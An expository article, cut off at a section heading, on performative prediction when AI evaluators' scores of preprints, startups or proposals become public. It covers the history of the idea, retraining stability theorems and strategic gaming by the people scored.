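# Performative prediction when AI evaluators' judgments become public signals

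## How a published AI judgment can change what it judges

Performative prediction is the study of predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. It began with economic forecasts and now also covers AI systems that grade people's work. In June 2026, for example, QED Science (2026), a company that uses AI to assess research, announced that it had scored 57,455 preprints for originality and validity. The preprints came from bioRxiv, a server where biologists post papers before journal review. The company published the top 574 as a list called "The 1%".

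The list cannot change those papers, but their authors will write more, and they now know that somebody is scoring. Readers short of time may start with the 574 papers on the list, and a funder may favor a laboratory that made it. If any of this happens, this year's scores will partly shape next year's preprints.

An AI evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or recommends papers, proposals, companies or products. Its judgment becomes a public signal once the people being scored, or those who deal with them, can see it and act on it. Performativity is the causal effect of a prediction or score on the thing it predicts or measures. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* traces the word to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who used "performative" in a 1956 radio talk to describe utterances that do something, such as saying "I do" at a wedding.

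The economists Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, distinguished private predictions from public ones. According to *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023), a private prediction in their sense has no causal power, while a public one can alter the course of events. A prediction can therefore count as public without being published, if someone acts on it. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank whose model estimates each customer's risk of default. If the bank charges riskier-looking customers more interest, the higher payments make default more likely, even if the customers never see the estimates. A prediction would be private if the forecaster sealed it in an envelope and opened it only after the event.

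Acting on a prediction can make the predicted outcome more likely or less likely. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives a hospital example of each. In the first, a model predicts that a patient will probably die, so the clinicians withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies. This prediction is self-fulfilling, and it will look accurate in the hospital's records even if the patient could have lived. In the second, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital after discharge, so the hospital arranges follow-up care and the patient stays well. This prediction is self-negating, and it will look like an error in the records even though it was a useful warning. A track record that builds up after people have started acting on predictions is therefore a poor guide to how good the predictions were. This is a problem for AI evaluators, because the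 natural way to validate one is to compare its scores with what happened later.

Performativity isn't a defect in itself. Some American school districts predict which pupils are unlikely to graduate so that they can help them, and these districts want those predictions to turn out wrong.

### Three routes from a score back to the thing scored

A published score can affect what it judges through the people scored, their audience, or the evaluator's own retraining. In an invented example, an accelerator (a firm that gives young companies a little money and advice) uses an AI evaluator to read applications and estimate each startup's chance of raising further funding within two years. The accelerator posts the estimates on its website. One startup, which makes scheduling software for clinics, gets 30%.

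To raise their score, the founders study the startups at the top of the list and work out that the evaluator gives higher scores to companies with pilot customers. They could spend the spring getting four clinics to use the software, then find and fix its problems. Or they could ask four friends who run clinics to sign letters that commit nobody to anything. Suppose the evaluator reads only "four pilot customers", so either course raises the score to 45%. Getting real users is improvement, because it raises the score by raising the quality the score stands for, while collecting empty letters is gaming, because the quality stays the same.

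Investors also read the list, and their response can change a company's prospects without any effort from the founders. Suppose a rival of equal merit scored 25% only because its application was clumsier, and that either company would have had a 35% chance of raising money without publication. Investors give the higher scorer more meetings. Over two years, companies in its position raise money 43% of the time and companies in the rival's position 27% of the time. Publication has cut the evaluator's error from ten percentage points to two without any improvement in the evaluator. The reported difference between the companies did not exist at first, but it has become real because one now has staff and customers that the other could not afford. If investors instead avoided high scorers because they expected an overpriced deal, publishing the list would make its scores less accurate.

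The accelerator then retrains its evaluator, refitting it on the two years of results that its earlier scores helped to produce. Startups with pilot letters did raise more money in those data, partly because the old scores led investors to them, so the new evaluator may well keep rewarding letters. The data are distorted further if the accelerator keeps records only on companies it backed. Fybish and Susnjak describe a parallel in lending, where a bank's later training data may contain only the loans that its earlier model led it to approve, and so omit the good applicants it wrongly rejected.

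These effects can oppose each other. If enough founders collect empty letters, the letters will stop predicting anything, and retraining should reduce their weight. If investors keep following the score, their funding will keep the letters predictive. Which effect is larger depends on how strongly each group responds, which has to be measured.

Gaming on its own is familiar as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it their target. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that performativity covers more than gaming. When drivers follow a navigation app onto an empty road and clog it, they make the app's prediction wrong without manipulating anything.

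### Who gets to see the score

How much a judgment can change what it judges depends on who sees it. In the most private case, only the author does. bioRxiv's *q.e.d Science* (2025) tells authors how to send a preprint to the company for an AI review, which they can also get before posting a paper. Readers and funders don't see the result, so only the author can respond to it, and there is little to gain from fooling the reviewer. Christian Rudolph, who studies DNA replication at Brunel University, describes such a response in *Can AI Judge Study Quality?* (Spichak, 2026). An AI tool then called Paper Wizard found a gap in one of his manuscripts and suggested further experiments. He ran them and says they improved the final publication. This is only one researcher's account, and Rudolph adds that these tools sometimes recommend extensive experiments that would change the scope of a study.

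Private feedback seems more concerning when the same company also publishes a ranking, because an author could, in principle, use the confidential review to revise their work for a higher rank.

A second arrangement is a private screening whose criteria leak. A funder might sort proposals with an AI evaluator and publish neither the scores nor the rules, but applicants could still infer some criteria from colleagues' rejections. If they learn that having pilot customers helps, they work on that one item without seeing whether their score changes. Kehrenberg and colleagues imagine a family that buys books after learning that a model of pupils' success uses the number of books in the home. Whether this is gaming depends on whether anyone reads them. Leaks presumably also reach well-connected applicants first, which a fully public rule would avoid.

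A score that everyone can see can change what it judges by any of these routes. "The 1%" is close to this, although it reveals only that the other 56,881 preprints missed the list. Blekhman writes in *My Peer Review of The 1%* that bioRxiv receives thousands of manuscripts a month and that interesting work gets buried. A ready-made selection is most tempting under those conditions. The company's release also compares research funders by the share of their papers that made the list, so funders now have a score to consider too.

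### From business forecasts to option prices

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner begin with Oskar Morgenstern, later a founder of game theory, who argued in a 1928 thesis that the economic theory and statistics of the day could not make economic forecasting work. He reasoned that any forecast with enough authority and reach would cause economic activity that would change the outcome. Grunberg and Modigliani answered in 1954 that a forecaster can in principle allow for this reaction and publish a figure that comes true, provided the outcome responds to the forecast without sudden jumps.

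In sociology, Merton's *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy* (1948) illustrates the problem with an invented example of a sound bank that fails in 1932 because depositors hear a rumour of insolvency and withdraw their money. Merton contrasts this with predictions of the return of Halley's comet, which do not affect its orbit. For him, the prophecy is false at the outset, and the harm lasts because the prophet can cite the bank's failure as proof. He mentions the opposite case, a "suicidal prophecy" that prevents its own fulfilment, only in a footnote. Later scholars kept rediscovering the idea, and *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies* (2009), a handbook chapter, lists Karl Popper's "Oedipus effect" among its other names.

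An AI score need not start out false, so the sociologist Donald MacKenzie's work on the Black-Scholes formula is probably the closer model. The 1973 formula gives a theoretical price for an option, the right to buy or sell a share at a set price by a set date. *An Equation and its Worlds* (MacKenzie, 2003) reports that prices on the new Chicago options exchange at first differed from the formula's. Fischer Black, who helped develop the formula, sold traders sheets of theoretical prices. Traders used them to sell options that looked overpriced and buy options that looked cheap, and by the second half of the 1970s the discrepancies had become economically insignificant. The fit deteriorated again after the crash of October 1987. *Constructing a market, performing theory* (MacKenzie and Millo, 2003) concludes that the theory succeeded because the market moved toward it, not because it had discovered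 existing price patterns.

In *An Engine, Not a Camera*, MacKenzie (2006) distinguishes between using a model and being changed by it, a distinction that also matters for AI evaluators. Investors could subscribe to an AI evaluator's startup scores and quote them in their memos, yet fund the same companies they would have funded without the scores. When using a model does have an effect, it may make the world more like the model or less like it. MacKenzie calls the second possibility counterperformativity.

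He also disputes Merton's suggestion that a belief which makes itself true must have been arbitrary. If Black and Scholes had made an algebra mistake and published double the right price, traders who relied on the formula would have systematically lost money and soon stopped using it. The check on AI evaluators is weaker. An investor who follows an inaccurate startup score may eventually lose money on it, but a scientist who reads the wrong 574 papers may never learn that they were the wrong ones.

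Brisset (2017), in *On Performativity*, denies that the options model ever became self-fulfilling and takes the 1987 crash as proof that finance never fitted the model's underlying theory. Part of the disagreement is over what has to come true for a model to count as self-fulfilling. MacKenzie concedes that one central assumption, about the statistical pattern of share-price movements, did not become more realistic. He bases his case on option prices and other market conditions, such as the cost of trading. The same ambiguity applies to AI scores, since a startup that raises money because of a high score has fulfilled the prediction but may be no better a company.

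Juan Perdomo and colleagues brought the subject into machine learning with a 2020 paper. This shifted the focus from a single forecast for a whole economy, which Morgenstern had considered, to separate predictions about individual people or items. Each prediction can change what happens to the person or item it describes.

### What the evidence can show

MacKenzie acknowledges that performativity is hard to prove. If prices move towards a model's predictions after traders adopt it, performativity could be the cause, but so could something else that changed in the same years. Measuring the effect of publishing a startup's score would require comparing what happens to the startup when the score is published with what happens when it is withheld, and nobody can observe both.

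In mathematical theory, the amount people respond to a prediction is an assumption, from which one can work out whether repeated retraining settles down and where. Measuring that response requires controlled experiments that randomly assign who learns that an algorithm is scoring them. Volunteers in these experiments usually have little at stake and little time, so they may respond less inventively than a founder with a livelihood at stake and two years to adapt.

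Experiments on the AI evaluators themselves are easier to run. A researcher rewrites a paper without changing its findings, scores it again and measures how much the score changes. This shows how much authors could gain by gaming the evaluator, but not whether they do so. Randomly shuffling a ranking shows how much attention depends on position rather than merit, but seldom shows how the people ranked respond the following year.

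Market data, such as house valuations or university rankings, involve real money and longer periods than experiments do, but they bring back MacKenzie's difficulty in full. Researchers can reduce that difficulty where chance or an arbitrary rule, such as a rounding threshold, gives nearly identical items different scores. Records of AI evaluators in use are the most directly relevant evidence, but the weakest for establishing causes. Researchers can use them to show that a funder screens proposals with AI or that an author revised after an AI review. But when a company releases a whole ranking on one day, there is no unaffected group for comparison, and much of the record comes from the firms that build the evaluators.

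## Theory: whether a published prediction can come true and stay true

Grunberg and Modigliani's 1954 answer to Morgenstern relies on a short theorem. Herbert Simon proved a version of it the same year, for election forecasts that might draw voters toward the likely winner or toward the underdog. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner name the theorem after Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon, and give a one-dimensional proof that needs only basic calculus.

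An accelerator publishes a score y between 0 and 1 for a startup, and the response function R(y) gives the startup's chance of raising money once investors have seen that score. A fixed point is a score for which R(y) = y, so the prediction still comes true after publication. By the theorem, at least one fixed point exists if R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the score never makes the chance of raising money jump.

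The proof uses the gap R(y) − y. Because R(y) is a probability between 0 and 1, the gap is at least zero at y = 0 and at most zero at y = 1. If the gap is continuous, it must therefore equal zero at some score from 0 to 1, and at that score R(y) = y. Similarly, a line drawn from the left edge of a square to the right edge without lifting the pencil must touch the diagonal.

The theorem establishes only that a fixed point exists. There may be several, a forecaster may have no practical way to reach any of them, and any it does reach may be a bad outcome.

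### A gentle response and a funding cutoff

Suppose R(y), the share of similar startups that raise money after the accelerator publishes a score of y, is 0.2 + 0.6y. Solving y = 0.2 + 0.6y gives one fixed point, 0.5. If the accelerator first publishes 0.9, 74% of the startups raise money. It retrains and publishes 0.74 for the next group, of which 64.4% raise money, so the next score is 0.644. Each round removes 40% of the remaining distance to 0.5, so the scores approach 0.5 from any starting point. Researchers have measured this kind of damping in house prices.

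*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) analyzes responses of this form. The 0.2 is what Hardt calls a stable signal, a part of the outcome that doesn't depend on the score, such as a product's intrinsic quality. The 0.6 is the strength of the feedback. The fixed point equals the signal divided by one minus the feedback, so here publication multiplies the signal by 2.5. If the feedback is below 1 and the same for every startup, the multiplication doesn't change their order.

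Hardt also allows the feedback to differ between items, which can change their order. A startup with a signal of 0.3 and feedback of 0.2, in a field where investors mostly ignore scores, settles at 0.375. A startup with a weaker signal of 0.2 but stronger feedback of 0.6 settles at 0.5. Both predictions come true, and retraining would never reverse the ranking, even though the second startup ranks first only because scores influence its investors more.

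When a decision depends on a cutoff, a small change in a score can cause a large change in the outcome. Suppose a funder backs every project that scores at least 0.5, and that funded projects succeed 80% of the time and unfunded ones 10% of the time. For the same project, a score of 0.8 would come true because it leads to funding, and a score of 0.1 would come true because it leads to rejection. An evaluator that starts at 0.55 moves to 0.8, while one that starts at 0.45 drops to 0.1, and both then stay there. Either evaluator would build up a record of accurate scores, and the funder could not tell from that record that the other score would also have come true.

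The jump can also go the other way. Farina and Perdomo (2026) note in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* that school districts that help pupils at risk of not graduating often help those who score below a cutoff, and that in Wisconsin the graduation rate jumps at that cutoff. Suppose a funder mentors projects that score below 0.5, which then succeed 70% of the time, while projects at or above 0.5 get no mentoring and succeed 30% of the time. No fixed point exists, because any score of 0.5 or more leads to 0.3 and any lower score leads to 0.7, so retraining alternates between the two forever.

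This problem can persist even when there are several funders whose cutoffs differ slightly. Suppose the success rate falls evenly from 0.7 to 0.3 as the score rises from 0.45 to 0.55. The response is now continuous, so the theorem applies, and 0.5 is a fixed point and therefore a correct public prediction. But if the evaluator starts at 0.52, the next score is 0.42, and after that the scores alternate between 0.7 and 0.3. Between 0.45 and 0.55 the response has a slope of −4, so an error of 0.01 becomes an error of 0.04 in the opposite direction. Ordinary retraining therefore won't reach 0.5 unless it starts there.

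### From one score to a whole evaluator

When an AI evaluator scores thousands of applications by one rule, both what applicants submit and how they fare may change in response. The 2020 framework from Perdomo and colleagues covers both changes. In it, θ stands for the numbers in the evaluator that training adjusts. The distribution map D assigns to each θ the distribution of applications and outcomes that would appear if that evaluator were in use. The basic framework assumes that the same evaluator always produces the same distribution, regardless of which evaluators came before it. This assumption would fail if founders still wrote for last year's evaluator.

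The framework defines a good evaluator in two ways. An evaluator is performatively stable if no other evaluator would have a lower error on the data that the first one produces. It is performatively optimal if its error on the data it produces is no higher than any other evaluator's error on the data that other evaluator produces. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, where people hear nothing that challenges their beliefs.

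An accelerator can check stability with the data it has by retraining and seeing whether it gets the same evaluator. Optimality is much harder to check, as Kehrenberg and colleagues explain, because the accelerator would need to know how every other evaluator would perform on data nobody has collected.

The two notions can favor different scores even for the gentle response 0.2 + 0.6y. Error here is the average squared difference between the score and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. At the stable score of 0.5, half the startups succeed and the error is 0.25. If the accelerator publishes 0, only 20% succeed, and if it publishes 1, 80% succeed, but the error is 0.20 in both cases. The score of 0.5 is the only one that matches the startups' actual chance of success, yet no other score between 0 and 1 has a larger error.

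A prediction can therefore be "optimal" in this literature without being honest or good for the people scored. The scores of 0 and 1 both misstate the chances by 20 percentage points, but they do well on squared error because they make the startups' results more predictable. The two scores also have the same squared error, although four times as many companies raise money when scored 1 as when scored 0. A funder that cares about this difference has to build it into the error measure.

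### When retraining settles down

The central theorem of the 2020 paper gives a condition under which retraining reaches a stable evaluator. It involves three quantities:

- ε is the sensitivity of the data. If the settings change by some distance, the data change by at most ε times that distance. The change in the data is the average distance one would have to move the data points to turn one dataset into the other.
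- β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes when a data point moves. The loss is the error on a single case, and its slope is the rate at which it changes with the settings.
- γ is the least curvature of the loss. When γ is large, error rises steeply on either side of the best evaluator, so the data pin that evaluator down firmly.

If ρ = εβ/γ is below 1, exactly one evaluator is stable, and each round of retraining multiplies the current evaluator's distance from it by at most ρ.

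The proof compares two evaluators, θ and φ. G(θ) is the evaluator that results from retraining on the data θ produces, and G(φ) is the same for φ.

1. G(φ) is the best evaluator on φ's data, so the average slope of the loss there is zero.
2. Replace φ's data with θ's. The data move by at most ε times the distance between θ and φ, so the slope at G(φ) changes by at most βε times that distance.
3. On θ's data, the slope at any evaluator is at least γ times its distance from the best one, which is G(θ).
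4. The distance between G(φ) and G(θ) is therefore at most εβ/γ times the distance between θ and φ.

Retraining thus pulls any two evaluators closer together when ρ is below 1. There can be at most one stable evaluator, because retraining would leave two stable evaluators where they were. Banach's fixed-point theorem, a standard result, guarantees that one exists, and repeated retraining converges to it. In the gentle example, β and γ are both 2 and ε is 0.6, so ρ is 0.6, the rate at which the scores approached 0.5. The smoothed cutoff has a ρ of 4.

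Perdomo and colleagues also show that the distance d between a stable evaluator and an optimal one is at most 2Lε/γ, where L is the most that the loss can change per unit of movement in the data. Because of the curvature, the optimal evaluator's error on the stable evaluator's data is at least γd²/2 higher than the stable evaluator's. On its own data, the optimal evaluator's error is no higher than the stable evaluator's error on the stable evaluator's data. Moving the optimal evaluator from the stable evaluator's data to its own must therefore lower its error by at least γd²/2. This change of data can lower the error by at most Lεd, so γd²/2 ≤ Lεd, which gives d ≤ 2Lε/γ.

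When people barely respond to scores, ε is close to zero and a stable evaluator is nearly optimal. When they respond moderately, the bound on its distance from the optimum is much larger. In the gentle example, the bound is 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the true distance is 0.5. Retraining converges quickly in that example, but to the score with the largest error.

The theorem's three assumptions are also hard to meet, and according to Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, retraining is no longer guaranteed to converge if any one of them is dropped. A hard cutoff makes the sensitivity infinite. Most current AI evaluators are built on neural networks, whose loss generally lacks the required curvature. The theorem is probably most useful for an accelerator that keeps its AI model fixed and refits only a few weights on the model's outputs.

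### When the feedback is strong

If ρ is above 1 but finite, a stable evaluator still exists, but better search methods than plain retraining may also struggle to find one. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) proves that finding even an approximately stable evaluator is in general "PPAD-hard" once ρ is slightly above 1.

PPAD is a class of search problems in which a solution always exists but may be very hard to find. The search is like walking through an enormous building in which every room has at most one door in and one door out. If you start in a room with only a way out, you must eventually reach a room with no exit, but the building may have more rooms than any computer could visit. A fast method for a PPAD-hard problem would give a fast method for every problem in PPAD, including finding a Nash equilibrium, a set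 of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only their own. Nobody knows of such a method, and Anagnostides and colleagues consider one unlikely.

The problem remains hard even when the loss is quadratic and the data respond linearly to the settings. The linear example above took one line to solve because it had only one setting. With hundreds of settings, each confined to a range and each affecting the data that determine the others, one has to work out which settings end up at the edge of their range, and the number of combinations multiplies with every setting added.

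How close ρ can be to 1 before the problem becomes hard depends on the precision required. By the paper's constants, a tolerance of 0.0001 is already hard for some problems with a ρ of about 1.007, while for looser tolerances the proof covers only larger values of ρ. For ρ much closer to 1, the researchers give an efficient algorithm. They also show that any method that learns only by trying an evaluator and seeing what retraining returns can need a number of trials that grows exponentially with the number of settings. These are worst-case results, and an accelerator with a dozen weights and well-behaved investors may never meet such a case. But they rule out a method that is fast in every case, unless fast algorithms for PPAD are found.

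Hardt is more optimistic about strong feedback. He regularizes the retraining objective by adding a penalty on large scores. For example, an outcome with no upper limit, such as millions of dollars raised, might equal 0.2 plus 1.5 times the published forecast. Ordinary retraining from a forecast of 1 gives 1.7, then 2.75, and keeps growing. With a penalty that halves every new forecast, the sequence settles at 0.4. That forecast is wrong, because publishing it leads to an outcome of 0.8. But if the feedback is the same for every startup, each forecast is proportional to that startup's stable signal, so the ranking is right, which may be all a funder needs.

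Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria. In the self-fulfilling cutoff example, a project with a score of 0.8 gets funded and succeeds 80% of the time, but the same penalty halves its next score to 0.4. It then falls below the cutoff, loses its funding and succeeds 10% of the time, so its score settles at 0.05, leaving only the bad fixed point. I think the two papers disagree less than they seem to, because Hardt assumes a stable signal and a mostly linear response, while the hardness result concerns the worst possible response. A penalty looks reasonable where investors react gradually but risky where a funder applies a hard cutoff.

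### Stability by lottery

Farina and Perdomo avoid both the missing fixed points and the hardness result by letting the accelerator draw an evaluator at random for each prediction from a set called a mixture. A mixture is stable if no single evaluator would have had a lower average error on the data that the mixture produces. They prove that one can always build a stable mixture, whatever the response, from the successive versions of an evaluator updated by a "no-regret" method, whose average error over many rounds approaches that of the best fixed choice in hindsight.

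Retraining on the whole history, instead of only the latest round, is often such a method. In the mentoring example, if the funder starts at 0.7 and then always publishes the average of all past success rates, the scores run 0.7, 0.3, 0.5, 0.43, 0.5, 0.46, 0.5, and approach the cutoff. After many rounds, a score drawn at random from these versions is almost always 0.5 or just below. The average score is then very close to the average outcome, so the funder has no reason to retrain.

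For an individual project, though, a score of 0.5 means no mentoring and a 30% chance, while a score of 0.499 means mentoring and a 70% chance. The evaluator has become stable by running a lottery at the cutoff. A funder might defend a lottery among proposals of nearly equal merit, but would presumably want to know that the evaluator was using one.

The process may also take longer than a funder can wait. The number of evaluators that must be deployed under the no-regret approach grows as a power of 1/τ, where τ is the tolerance. In *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) reduce this number to roughly d × log(1/τ), where d is the number of settings, using an algorithm that repeatedly cuts away part of the space of possible evaluators. They also prove that this number can hardly be reduced further for worst-case responses and small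 τ.

With ten settings and a tolerance of 0.001, the formula gives about 70 deployments, ignoring constants and smaller factors. A website that updates its evaluator every week would need less than a year and a half for that many, while a funder with one call for proposals a year would need about 70 years. The same paper shows that when ρ is at most 1, averaging the settings across the mixture gives a single stable evaluator, so the lottery is unnecessary. This works even when ρ is exactly 1, where plain retraining can fail.

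### Accurate predictions that are not worth having

In *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, Perdomo (2025) concludes that accurate public prediction is always possible if "accurate" means multicalibrated on the outcomes that occur after publication. A forecaster is calibrated if, for example, 30% of the startups it scores at 0.3 raise money. It is multicalibrated if this also holds within groups, such as biotech firms or first-time founders.

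Let x be what the forecaster knows about a startup, p the published score and y the outcome. A test is a function c(x, p) that sets how much weight each case gets. The forecaster passes the test if the average of c(x, p) × (y − p) is close to zero. If the only test weights every case equally, the average score just has to match the average outcome, which is the condition in the 1954 papers. Adding more tests makes the requirement stricter.

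Perdomo proves that an efficient algorithm can pass large collections of such tests for any response, even one with jumps, with an error that shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of observations. The outcomes must lie in a bounded range, and the scores may affect outcomes but not x, so the result does not cover founders who rewrite their applications to suit the evaluator.

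This seems to contradict the example with no fixed point, and Perdomo discusses a similar case. The chance of success is p + 0.01 if the score p is at most 0.5, and p − 0.01 if it is higher, so no single score comes true. The forecaster chooses at random, with equal probability, between 0.5 and a score slightly above it. The first is 0.01 too low and the second 0.01 too high, so the errors cancel on average. Any test that varies continuously with the score gives the two scores almost the same weight, so it can't detect either error.

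A test that jumps at 0.5 would detect the hidden errors. In the mentoring example, each of the two errors is 0.2, and the funder's decision about whom to mentor also jumps at 0.5. I would therefore put little weight on this kind of accuracy near a cutoff that somebody acts on.

Perdomo himself objects that the forecast is useless even when it passes. It gives everybody a chance of about one half, explains none of the variation in outcomes and has a squared error of 1/4, the highest that any constant score produces in this example. Always publishing 0 would make almost everyone fail, and always publishing 1 would make almost everyone succeed, so either policy would have an error of 0.01. Perdomo also proves that, for yes-or-no outcomes and squared error, suitably multicalibrated forecasts are performatively stable. An accelerator could therefore pass a calibration audit, find that retraining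 changes nothing, and still be publishing the least informative scores available. Perdomo suggests choosing an error measure that reflects what the predictions are for, which can include rewarding good outcomes directly.

### How an evaluator could measure its own effect

Nearly everything above depends on how strongly people respond to a score, which an accelerator doesn't know in advance. Hardt shows that if the response is linear and constant over time, the accelerator can calculate it from two rounds of retraining. In the first example, the scores were 0.9, 0.74 and 0.644, so they fell by 0.16 and then by 0.096. Dividing the second fall by the first gives the feedback, 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 × 0.9 from 0.74 gives the stable signal, 0.2. The accelerator can then skip the remaining rounds and publish 0.5.

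The method is fragile because any other change between rounds also affects the estimate. Suppose a funding boom raises the signal from 0.2 to 0.3 before the second retraining. The third score is then 0.744 instead of 0.644, and the estimated feedback drops from 0.6 to about zero. Hardt notes that the calculation no longer isolates the feedback once the response changes over time.

Comparing startups within one round avoids this, since they all face the same market. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang, 2022) works out when such a comparison is possible. The accelerator has to record each startup's application, the score it showed, and the outcome. It can then train a second model to predict the outcome from the application and the score, and use that model to estimate what would have happened under a different score.

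Recording is not enough to show the score's effect if the evaluator always gives the same score to the same application. Suppose the score equals a quality measure x, and the outcome is 0.5x plus 0.3 times the score. The records would look the same if the outcome were 0.8x and the score had no effect, so no amount of such data can separate the two explanations.

Random variation in the scores separates the effect of the score from the effect of everything else, because similar startups then receive different scores by chance. Scoring in a few fixed grades can also work, since startups just above and just below a boundary are nearly alike but receive different grades. This method assumes that the two effects add together, and away from the boundaries the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The effects can also be separated if the evaluator's formula is more complicated than the true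 relation between applications and outcomes.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested these conditions on US Census income data with simulated effects of prediction added. When the scoring rule was fixed and linear, forecasts for a new evaluator were worse with the score as an input than without it. With any of the three kinds of variation, the model that included the score did about as well as one trained directly on the new evaluator's data. A small amount of random noise was enough to produce this result.

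An accelerator could try this by tossing a coin for each startup that its evaluator scores at 0.6 and publishing either 0.55 or 0.65. With a feedback of 0.6, the two groups' success rates would differ by six percentage points. By the usual formula for comparing two proportions, the accelerator would need roughly 1,100 startups in each group for an 80% chance of detecting that difference. A large ranking of preprints could reach such numbers within months, but a single accelerator might need many years. Evaluators built on language models may already supply some of the randomness, because they often give slightly different scores when they read the same application twice.

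Deliberate noise harms the startups that randomly receive lower scores. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that in lending it would mean assigning interest rates at random, and that regulation is an obstacle. Their analysis also assumes that scores don't change the applications, which excludes strategic behavior, and that one person's score doesn't affect another's outcome.

The second assumption is doubtful for startups because investors can take only a limited number of meetings. For the two equally good rivals in the accelerator example, whose chances moved apart to 43% and 27%, a randomized comparison would estimate the effect of the higher score at 16 percentage points. The score would have moved money from one company to the other, but publishing the scores would not have raised the number of companies funded.

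## Theory: how the people scored respond

Founders who want an accelerator's money will probably change their applications to suit its evaluator. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model this as a game with two moves. The evaluator first publishes a rule f that accepts or rejects each application. An applicant with features x can then change them to x′ at a cost c(x, x′), and chooses the x′ that maximizes

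f(x′) − c(x, x′),

which is the benefit of the decision minus the cost of the change.

In a small example, an accelerator accepts every startup that scores at least 60 out of 100. Acceptance is worth 1 to a startup, rejection is worth 0, and each extra point costs 0.05 without improving the startup's quality. A startup that would honestly score 45 can reach 60 by spending 0.75, so it does. One that would honestly score 35 would have to spend 1.25, which is more than acceptance is worth, so it doesn't. The accelerator therefore accepts every startup that would honestly score above 40, although it wanted only those at 60 or above.

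If the accelerator anticipates this, it can raise the pass mark to 80. Only startups above 60 will then find it worthwhile to reach that mark, so the accelerator gets the companies it wanted even though nearly all the scores are inflated.

The accelerator has to know what gaming costs to set the mark this well. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient way to learn a nearly optimal rule when the cost is "separable", meaning that it equals a function of the new features minus a function of the old ones, or zero if that difference is negative. For general costs, they prove that even approximating the best rule is NP-hard, so no efficient method exists unless P = NP. They also tested their method on spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network. It beat a standard classifier when spammers gamed only a little, even with a rough estimate of the costs.

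*Strategic Classification in the Dark* (2021) drops the usual assumption that applicants know the scoring rule exactly. Instead, they estimate it from data such as other people's results. This is closer to the situation of a funder whose criteria leak than of one that publishes them.

### Who pays for the higher pass mark

A startup with an honest score of 65 used to be accepted without spending anything. With the mark at 80, it has to spend 0.75 on meaningless points, while a startup at 90 still spends nothing. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, define the social burden of a rule as the average cost that deserving applicants would have to incur to be accepted. They prove that any rule more accurate than an institution's best gaming-blind rule also imposes a higher social burden. The proof assumes that features predicting a better outcome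 always cost more to reach.

The burden is also uneven. If each point costs first-time founders 0.08, because they know fewer people who will sign letters, it is worthwhile for them to raise their score by at most 12.5 points. Reaching the pass mark from 65 would cost a first-time founder 1.20, so they don't try, while an experienced founder with an identical company passes. Milli and colleagues show that when one group's costs are a fixed multiple of another's, a higher pass mark never narrows the gap in burden and generally widens it.

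One group can bear more of the burden than another even when raising a score costs both the same. In a sample of 301,536 American credit scores, Milli and colleagues found that Black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did, so raising the lending threshold put more of the burden on Black borrowers. The study used real scores but had to assume the cost of raising them.

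### When effort goes into improvement

In this first model, every change is gaming. That is too pessimistic, because some founders will respond to a score by building a better product. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when an evaluator can encourage that kind of effort even though it sees only the results. In their model, an applicant divides a fixed amount of effort among several actions. Each action raises one or more visible features, and the evaluator combines these into a score.

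Suppose an accelerator sees two features, the number of pilot customers and weekly usage. A week of work on the product adds 2 points to both. A week of collecting empty letters adds 3 points to the customer count only, and a week of faking activity adds 3 points to usage only. If the accelerator scores customers alone, collecting letters adds 3 points a week to the score and product work adds 2. If it gives each feature half the weight, product work still adds 2 points a week, but either trick adds only 1.5. Product work is the best choice whenever the accelerator puts between one third and two thirds of the weight on customers and the rest on usage.

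The outcome changes if each trick adds 5 points. A founder who spends half a week on letters and half on fake activity then gains 2.5 points on each feature, compared with 2 from product work. Because the tricks together raise both features more, no choice of weights can make product work the better option, and neither can any more complex rule that rewards higher features.

Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that some rule can make the desired effort applicants' best choice exactly when applicants can't get better features by moving that effort to other actions. In that case, a simple weighted sum is enough. In their example, a review site ranks restaurants by both ratings and visits. A restaurant can buy either one separately, but better food raises both.

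The practical advice for an AI evaluator is to score several features that rise together with real quality but take separate tricks to fake. Following this advice gets harder as faking gets easier. Software that writes convincing letters and usage logs could make a 3-point trick worth 5 points without any change in the evaluator.

Kleinberg and Raghavan's applicants always want a higher score, while an applicant facing a pass mark only wants to clear it. In the model of *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025), people close to the mark prefer easy manipulation that may fail over harder improvement that is certain to work. The overall pattern of behavior depends on how much effort each option takes and how well it works, relative to the other. Moving the pass mark changes only which people choose which option, so an accelerator shouldn't expect a higher mark to replace gaming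 with real improvement.

Repeated scoring helps encourage real improvement over gaming. According to *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve* (2022), Harris and colleagues extended Kleinberg and Raghavan's model to several rounds in which improvement carries over and gaming doesn't, and found that the evaluator could encourage a wider range of good behavior. With the 5-point tricks and equal weights, a week of product work earns 2 points in this round and 2 more in the next, while a week of tricks earns 2.5 points once. Product work is then the better choice for a founder who expects to apply again and cares about the result.

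### Why higher stakes can make a score less informative

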